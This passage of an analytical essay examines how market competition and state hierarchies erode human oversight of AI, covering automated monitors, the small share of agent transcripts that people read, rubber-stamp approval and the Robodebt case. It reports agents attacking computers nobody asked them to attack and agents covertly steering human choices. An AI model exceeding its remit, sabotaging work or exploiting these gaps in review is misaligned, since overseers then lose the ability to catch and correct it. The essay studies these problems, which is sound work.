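These models imply that companies would gladly slow down together but would be reluctant to do it alone. Two of their leaders said much the same at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in an exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

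The following month, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics later held this against the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*. The models would predict this decision, because the commitments would have slowed Anthropic without binding its competitors.

Later, some 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces their statement in full in *Import AI 467*.

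In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but it made no such commitment to slow down. It therefore acted alone only where doing so would put it at little disadvantage in the race.

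Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, and that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that binds everyone equally lets the leader keep its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. But a leader may also have a sincere reason to slow down first. In one equilibrium of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firm in front pauses once it is too far ahead of what is safe, while the firm behind keeps racing to catch up.

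Two weeks after Amodei's essay, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. The lack of a speed limit matters in Gan's model. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also put more into making models stronger, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

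In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public attack on Anthropic just before the company sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

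In the race models, a company can consistently warn about a race while running in it, because it can sincerely prefer that everyone stop and still gain by continuing as long as the others do. But every company in the race can make this defense, and it is weaker than it sounds. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop of 18 percentage points is considerable, although it is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

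The companies' conduct in 2026 fits the incentives in the models well. It is much weaker evidence about how the number of rivals affects caution, because nobody observed the same companies with more or fewer rivals. Companies might also call for joint restraint because it is good publicity, or keep going because they think the danger is small.

### Races to the top

Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from the same month as the statement. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that a careful company can also start a "Race to the Top", because other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes and have to match its good practices to hire the same people. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes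 that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

This account comes from an interested party and includes no figures or named example, but some events are consistent with it. In mid-September, Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators, and by the end of the month five other companies had agreed to outside audits, though the White House helped bring that about. Amodei also wrote at length about the failure of OpenAI's agents, urged every company to act as if it had happened to them, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. A single national developer would have no competitor with a reason to publicize its failures.

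Customers also put pressure on developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. It reaches the opposite conclusion for catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the model of Armstrong and colleagues is changed so that teams regain, through customers' trust, half of the speed they lose to precautions. In a race where no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each would then choose twice as much safety (up to the maximum), the same improvement as halving the number of rivals. If teams regained all of the lost speed, they would have no reason to skimp on safety.

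But customers can reward only what they notice. They notice when a coding agent deletes their files, and they may even prefer a company that invites auditors. But a model that behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested also looks to them like a good product. Competition probably makes AI more reliable in everyday use, and it helps inexpensive, visible safety practices spread. So far it has not made any leading company slow down much because of a danger that customers can't see, although Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead.

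### Rival states

The teams in these models need not be companies. A country that merged its developers into one project, or an autocracy that never had more than one, would still be in a race if another country had its own project. The number of teams (*n*) may also fall while the enmity between them (*e*) rises. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, *n* and *e* affect the risk only through their product. Replacing six companies with two national projects would then leave the risk unchanged if the two states were three times as hostile to each other as the companies had been.

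States do seem likely to be more hostile. Amodei wants companies to slow down but not stop altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Secrecy would make this worse, because states could not easily tell whether their rivals had stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a state must race regardless of what its rival does, and argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

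Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the type of government. They assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Under this assumption, autocracies choose less safety, and a democracy racing against an autocracy chooses less than it would against another democracy. So even if pluralistic societies are naturally more careful, they may lose some of that advantage when they compete with societies that are not. The assumption is doubtful for AI takeover, though, because even a dictator who cares little about casualties would lose as much as anyone if AI took power from him.

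The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, was a centralized project in a democracy and was racing Germany. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany, its only serious rival, would lose.

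## How market competition removes human oversight

In the race models, caution is a single number that each team chooses. In a real AI company, much of it is the time people spend reading new code before the company uses it, looking into suspicious test results and deciding whether a model is ready for release. When AI does the rest of the work in a fraction of the time, the company ends up waiting for these people, and a company in a race has a reason to stop requiring their review.

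### What a human step costs

Suppose people do a share *h* of a process, measured by how long each part took before AI, and AI now does the rest *s* times as fast. A process that used to take 1 unit of time takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so the overall gain in speed is:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967. It gives these gains:

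| Share that people do | AI 2 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, cutting people's share of the work from 20% to 10% shortens a process from 0.28 units of time to 0.19, where one unit is the time people would take to do all the work themselves. That makes the company 47% faster. Cutting their share from 10% to zero saves the same 0.09 units, but it shortens the process from 0.19 units to 0.10, which makes the company 90% faster. Removing the same amount of human work therefore speeds up the company by a larger percentage when less of it remains.

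Keeping human reviewers also slows a company down more as AI improves. When AI doubles the speed of its part of the work, a company that keeps people on the last 10% is 9% slower than a rival that doesn't. When AI is ten times as fast, the company is 47% slower, and at a hundred times as fast it is 91% slower. Competitive pressure to drop the reviewers can therefore grow even if the number of rivals stays the same.

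The formula exaggerates the pressure somewhat, because it assumes that the steps follow one another and that only people slow the work. A researcher can supervise several agents at once, and experiments need computing time that extra agents can't shorten. If such experiments make up 30% of the original process and AI does its own part ten times as fast, removing the last 10% of human work raises the overall speedup from 2.2 to 2.7, an improvement of 24% instead of 90%. When chips are scarce, keeping human review therefore slows the work relatively little.

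The formula also leaves out the mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. If each bad job takes a full unit of time to repair, dropping the last 10% of human work no longer saves time once it causes more than 9% of jobs to go wrong. As long as AI makes many mistakes, a company has a selfish reason to keep people checking its work, but that reason weakens as AI gets better.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes a later finding by the company that sessions with Claude, its AI model, spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that figure is taken literally, sessions could finish in a fifth of the time without people. The company wouldn't necessarily get five times as much done, because an engineer can work on one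 session while others wait.

Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which human engineers had missed. So companies have a reason to hand over review beyond saving time, since an AI reviewer may well be better at catching ordinary bugs. It protects much less well against an agent that sabotages code if the reviewer is a copy of that agent or has the same flaw.

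### How far handoff has gone

Companies can hand over work, review and decisions to AI, and they have gone furthest with the work. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. By November, the company put the share above 90%. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

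The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of human control, since an engineer may have planned every line. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) measures control more directly, rating the company's AI research and development on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous AI). At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5.

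Claude also did much of the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report about the figures, Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The ratings might overstate AI's contribution, either because the model was biased in its own favor or because it treated a record of a task as proof that nobody helped. But if it rated both months the same way, the steep growth is probably real even if 26% is too high.

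METR's findings support a more modest view of how independently AI works. METR, an independent evaluator, spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

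Doubling the speed of the whole process is a small gain for a company whose AI writes nearly all the code, and Amdahl's law suggests why. If AI did its part ten times as fast and the whole process only doubled in speed, about 44% of the original time went to steps that did not speed up. That time would include both people's work and waiting for computers. If people account for much of it, Anthropic still has a lot to gain from removing them from the process.

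AI now does almost all of the review meant to catch dangerous behavior. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. One automated monitor checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another monitor reads finished transcripts and flags roughly 100,000 a week. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 of those.

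The fifty transcripts the team reads are one in 2,000 of those flagged. Since the monitor flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calculates that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that the team reads at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions went to a human reviewer. Neither count includes what engineers see when they direct the agents and look at the results, but an engineer who is checking whether a program works is not usually looking for sabotage.

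Such a small team could not cope with a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that each needed a human reader, a team that read 50 a week would take almost two years to get through them, though it would presumably work faster in an emergency.

People could not read everything AI agents write in any case. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by the evaluation group Apollo Research, estimates that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read what those agents wrote. Nobody needed to, because a computer verified the proof. Companies lose little by doing without human readers when a machine can check the answer conclusively. But no machine can conclusively check whether a new model has the goals its developer intended,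 so handing that part of the research over to AI is riskier.

It is hard to tell how much of the handoff is due to competition. Any developer that wants results sooner gains by removing a bottleneck, even a monopolist, though a monopolist would lose less by waiting. Anthropic writes that it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of AI development, which suggests that rivals affect how it works. The company has also written that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If that is right, a company that spends a few months on human review could fall behind permanently.

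Comparing companies under more and less competitive pressure would be a better test, but they don't publish comparable figures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could use them. OpenAI has since published how often its agents succeed at each type of research task, but not how much of the work they lead.

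### Decisions that people still make

People at the leading companies, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still set the general direction of research. They also have the final say over steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model.

Below that level, humans are doing less of the work. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, Claude agents researched whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results from 0%, for a strong model that does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not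 carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested whether models could choose the next step in somebody else's research. It gave models the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The selection favored the models, because the researchers' choices left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. As of April, the models were therefore poor replacements for a researcher's judgment, though useful for a second opinion.

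Senior decisions may have stayed with people partly because they take so little time. Suppose a person's final approval of a model takes 0.1% of the time in the original process, and AI does everything else. If AI is ten times as fast as people, keeping the approval reduces the company's speed by about 1%. At a hundred times as fast, the reduction is 9%, and at a thousand times, it is half. Competition should therefore remove lengthy checks well before it removes the final approval. Once those checks are gone, the person who gives the approval may know very little about what they are approving.

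Human sign-off may not last long either. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI companies expect to complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it was considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which decisions.

### When people approve without checking

A company can also keep a human overseer who no longer checks much. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. They base this on earlier research on automation and early studies of people who work with AI, and ran no experiment of their own.

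Oversight first weakens because AI agents give people too much to review. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and after enough harmless requests the user stops reading them carefully. The agent also produces plans, code and explanations faster than anyone can follow. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own view tend to agree with it, and under time pressure they take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

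Skills may then fade from lack of use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the better a machine works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency when they must step in. One Anthropic employee said that about five months had passed since they last wrote any code themselves. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." In a February 2026 report on one of its models, the company acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

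Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could make the agents worse. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward those qualities, which will make the next round of review even more careless. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

Even experts can do worse with automated help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked possible tumors. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers with the software. That is a small group, and the result doesn't mean that the software made the other 44 worse. It is still a warning for AI companies, because they rely on their best people to catch what the machines miss.

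Reviewers' standards may also shift without their noticing. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 57 researchers judge AI-generated ideas. Their ratings of one unchanged idea rose gradually as they worked. An AI company that asks the same staff to approve proposals all day might get more approvals in the afternoon than in the morning, even if the proposals were no better.

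*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a study of research decisions by Anthropic's Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, comes closer to the problem of a misaligned agent than the mammogram study, where the software's errors were unintentional. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the participants' agents had covert instructions to favor a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How alarming this is depends on what they would have chosen without the agent. If there were two equally attractive options, people deciding alone would pick the favored one half the time. A rate of 86% would then mean that about 72% of people followed the agent while the rest made up their own minds.

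People learned not to trust every search result, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents will be harder. A search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and judging a long series of actions as they happen is much harder. That seems right, but there is considerably stronger evidence that people approve agents' actions too readily than that working with agents does lasting damage to their judgment. The evidence for lasting damage comes largely from personal accounts and studies of other tools.

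Companies could do a lot to keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to see who catches them, rotating people between tasks, and not letting anyone approve work they stand to benefit from. All of these take time or money, so competition puts companies under as much pressure to cut them as to cut the review itself. Early research also suggests that users like a system less when it is designed to stop them relying on it too much.

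The leading AI companies have so far tested their automated monitors more than the human reviewers behind them. Apollo has planted flaws in agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss, but nobody has published such a test of the reviewers. Anthropic said in August that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

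If people check less, oversight depends more on AI monitors, and monitoring is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

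### What keeps people involved

Competition also gives companies reasons to keep human reviewers. Companies lose money and customers when their systems fail, courts award damages, and insurers and regulators set conditions. How well these pressures work depends mainly on who is harmed by the failure.

Suppose that human review costs a company $10 million a year in delays and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, ten times what it costs. But if the company itself would lose only $5 billion in the disaster and outsiders would bear the rest, the review is worth just $5 million a year to the company. A company that cares only about profit will drop it. (The numbers are invented.)

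A company has a strong incentive to prevent damage when it would bear most of the loss itself. An outage of claude.ai immediately costs Anthropic money and annoys its customers, so the company would want someone or something to look for bugs even if no law required it. In an AI takeover, the company would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Its owners and staff would suffer along with everyone else, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but that reason doesn't account for the harm to eight billion other people.

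Customers' first concern is protecting themselves, and a hospital or bank that would have to answer for an AI agent's mistakes can insist that a person approve anything important. Many other customers seem to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an automatic mode for their coding agents, in which an AI system screens the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic described its version as "a safer way to skip permissions". Customers also buy the finished product, so they have little influence over who reviews the experiments inside the AI company, where a misaligned model could shape its successor.

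Liability can help outsiders because it makes the company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. If courts could make the company in the example pay $20 billion, human review would be worth $20 million a year to it, and it would keep the reviewers. Liability probably works best for harms of moderate size with a clear cause, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and there might be no courts to hear a lawsuit after a takeover.

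Liability can also preserve oversight in name only, since a company that fears lawsuits may want a person to sign off mainly so that somebody else takes the blame. Mitchell and colleagues note that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, whom AI companies tell to check outputs and prevent harm but don't equip to do it well.

Insurers could require human review as a condition of cover, and would have good reason to if claims records showed that it prevented losses, but no such records exist for AI takeovers. A flaw shared by several developers could also bring claims from all of them at once, the kind of loss insurers try hardest to avoid. And because a policy pays only up to a limit, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it.

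A more basic weakness of these private pressures is that customers, courts and insurers care mostly about whether a system is reliable, and hardly at all about whether a human or a machine makes it so. If AI reviewers catch more ordinary bugs than people do, an insurer might charge a company more for insisting on human review. Market pressure could then reduce everyday accidents while removing the people who might have noticed a misaligned model.

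Regulation may be the strongest force for preserving human oversight, because it can require human review for its own sake and impose the same delay on every competitor. The EU's AI Act already treats effective human oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing these systems must be able to spot anomalies, resist the tendency to trust the system too much, and override it. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this.

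The rules cover less of what happens inside AI companies. California and New York require leading developers to publish safety frameworks or reports, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* finds that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report how automated their research is. Governments would also need to find out whether the remaining human reviewers are effective, since a tired employee who approves everything still satisfies a rule that only requires a human signature.

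The US government already tests airport security staff by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens and recording how often they notice. Apollo proposes a similar test for AI companies, in which testers would plant flaws in agents' work and report how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate their usual performance somewhat. Even so, a company that had to publish its score could no longer cut reviewers' time without anyone noticing. A national rule requiring this would protect a careful company from its domestic rivals, but not from foreign competitors who are free to ignore it.

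## How state hierarchies remove human oversight

Companies cut human review mainly because it slows them down, but a ruler may cut it because the people who carry out his orders can refuse them or turn on him.

### Why a ruler would prefer machines

In political science, selectorate theory holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose support they depend on. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, applies the theory to weapons that need no human operator. A leader who could repress people cheaply with machines would not need a large police force or militia, and could stop buying his supporters' loyalty.

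The political scientist Michael Horowitz made a similar point about armies in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so they like the idea of handing some military decisions to algorithms. He added that democracies have their own motive, since machines put fewer soldiers at risk and make war less of a burden on the population. His argument is about incentives and does not establish that autocracies have automated more than democracies.

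A soldier's ability to refuse is a danger to the ruler but a safeguard against a misaligned AI. Suppose that an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through ten commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65%. If machines replace eight of the commanders, it falls to 19%. An AI that issued orders in the ruler's name would face the same commanders, so a ruler who automates to protect himself from mutiny also removes people who might have stopped the AI. (Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and one refusal may not be enough.)

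The ruler still depends on engineers to build, update and repair the machines, and a suspicious ruler may not trust a few engineers any more than he trusted thousands of soldiers. That could stop the most paranoid rulers from automating very far.

### Why officials defer to an approved system

Officials lower down have their own reasons to stop checking an AI system's recommendations. If an official's superiors chose the system, they will probably punish him more for overriding it when it is right than for following it when it is wrong. If the punishment is nine times as severe, he is better off overriding the system only when he is more than 90% sure that it has made a mistake. With equal punishments, the threshold would be 50%. Under the unequal punishments, an official who thinks there is an 80% chance of a mistake therefore follows the recommendation, and his superiors never hear of his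 doubts.

Other officials defer because they trust the system too much to look for errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that this could be disastrous if the system is used to detect missile launches. Such overconfidence is a concern in democracies too. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz about the Pentagon's rules, presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a bigger worry than killer drones.

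The leaders of a hierarchy can also put the same AI system in every office with a single order. If each ministry chose its own system, officials in one ministry might notice that another ministry's system was behaving oddly. When every ministry uses the same system, its errors look normal because officials have no different system to compare it with.

### What *AI-tocracy* measured

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local public security agencies in China bought more facial recognition after political unrest in their area. The study combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, of which 28,023 were between AI firms and public security agencies.

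Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but not police budgets. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies did not have this effect. Agencies with more facial recognition also later hired fewer police, and more of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs.

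These results fit the idea that rulers use machines to depend less on people, but they do not show that human oversight declined. The data on purchases, protests and police hiring do not measure whether officers check a match before making an arrest, or how often they overrule the software. A desk officer might review matches more carefully than a patrolman would, or might approve them without looking. Facial recognition also only identifies people, and the police still decide what to do with them. And since unrest fell, the regime apparently still controlled the technology and got what it wanted from it.

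The study also complicates the idea that one order applies everywhere. Its main analysis covers contracts that local governments signed, not those of the central and provincial governments. Some local buyers were contributing to national surveillance programs, but they did not all buy the same system on the same day.

### Why a ruling party might keep AI under control

A party that tolerates no rivals has a strong reason to keep AI subordinate. Beraja and colleagues mention Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, who they say was detained for months after angering the Chinese Communist Party. Such a party would presumably react at least as strongly to an AI system acting independently, if it recognized that this was happening.

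China's leaders have begun to talk about this danger in public. On July 8, 2026, Xi Jinping told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes as an escalation in his rhetoric. Nine days later, he ended a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to "improve measures to guard against loss of control", as translated in Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

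*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not contain the phrase. In it, Xi wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

Xi may not mean the same thing by "control" as alignment researchers do. Arcesati points out that the word in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she sees no clear sign that the leadership is worried about misalignment in the researchers' sense. The difference matters because a misaligned AI that gave approved answers about the party could pass a test of political control for as long as obedience served its goals.

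A November essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned much more explicitly that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may represent only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing AI development.

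Also in November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. It is not yet clear how strict such a law would be or whether anyone would enforce it against a leading developer. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that China has so far concentrated on the safety of applications and imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

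The party does enforce its rules when they concern politics. Webster describes China's regulation of AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring, and notes that some political discipline is built into the models. He also thinks the government could certainly stop a company from releasing a model, though it has let the leading developers go ahead. So the party can act quickly against AI that it sees as a threat, but hidden goals are harder to recognize than banned opinions.

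Fear of rivals also makes it harder to create an effective inspector. As Harari noted, a body that supervises a ruler's AI limits the ruler's own power. A ruling party might therefore tightly control private companies' AI but let no independent inspector examine the systems its own army and security services use.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Elected governments also run hierarchies. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used an automated system known as Robodebt to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The system made a crude calculation and used no AI in the modern sense, but it shows how a democratic state can remove people from hundreds of thousands of decisions.

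The royal commission that investigated the scheme described the old procedure in its overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Each year, the welfare department compared the incomes people had reported to it with what their employers had told the tax office. Compliance officers then reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious cases. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details before deciding whether the person owed anything.

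The government wanted to review 866,857 past discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It expected a package of measures centered on this one to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department therefore aimed to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on its side. People received a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online, and officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off it.

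If someone did not reply, or could not produce old payslips, the system spread their income evenly over the period their employer had reported. For example, if a person earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, the system would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, treat the amounts in the benefit period as undeclared, and raise a debt. By January 2017, this averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

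People inside the government knew about the problem from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers in the welfare policy department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The commission found that "a pervasive sense of pressure filtered down the management hierarchy", because senior officials knew their minister wanted savings and a crackdown on cheats.

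In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases officers used to review in a year. By December, newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts. Ministers responded by attacking people who complained, and officials gave misleading answers to the Ombudsman, who was investigating whether the scheme was legal. The department carried on even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

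The Robodebt scheme ended only in November 2019, the month victims brought a class action, and the Federal Court found it unlawful late that year. It had run for more than four years by then, almost three of them after the press had made its errors widely known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. The Australian Prime Minister's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

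In 2020, the government reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and the prime minister apologized, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts. The royal commission began only in August 2022, too late to stop the scheme, but it uncovered who had known what. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents led to a second settlement in June 2026 of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the original A$112 million. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

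The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that agencies publish the rules their systems follow, and that a public body audit those systems. The government promised to consider a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

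Robodebt is evidence for both sides of the argument about pluralism. A tribunal, the press and the courts could all contradict the government, and they eventually won. But they took years, even though they were stopping a simple formula that could not resist them and its victims received letters showing the results. A misaligned AI inside a government might leave outsiders far less evidence. Robodebt also shows that officials in a democracy can remove human checks because their superiors want to save money, even when nobody fears a mutiny.

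### Competition among Chinese developers

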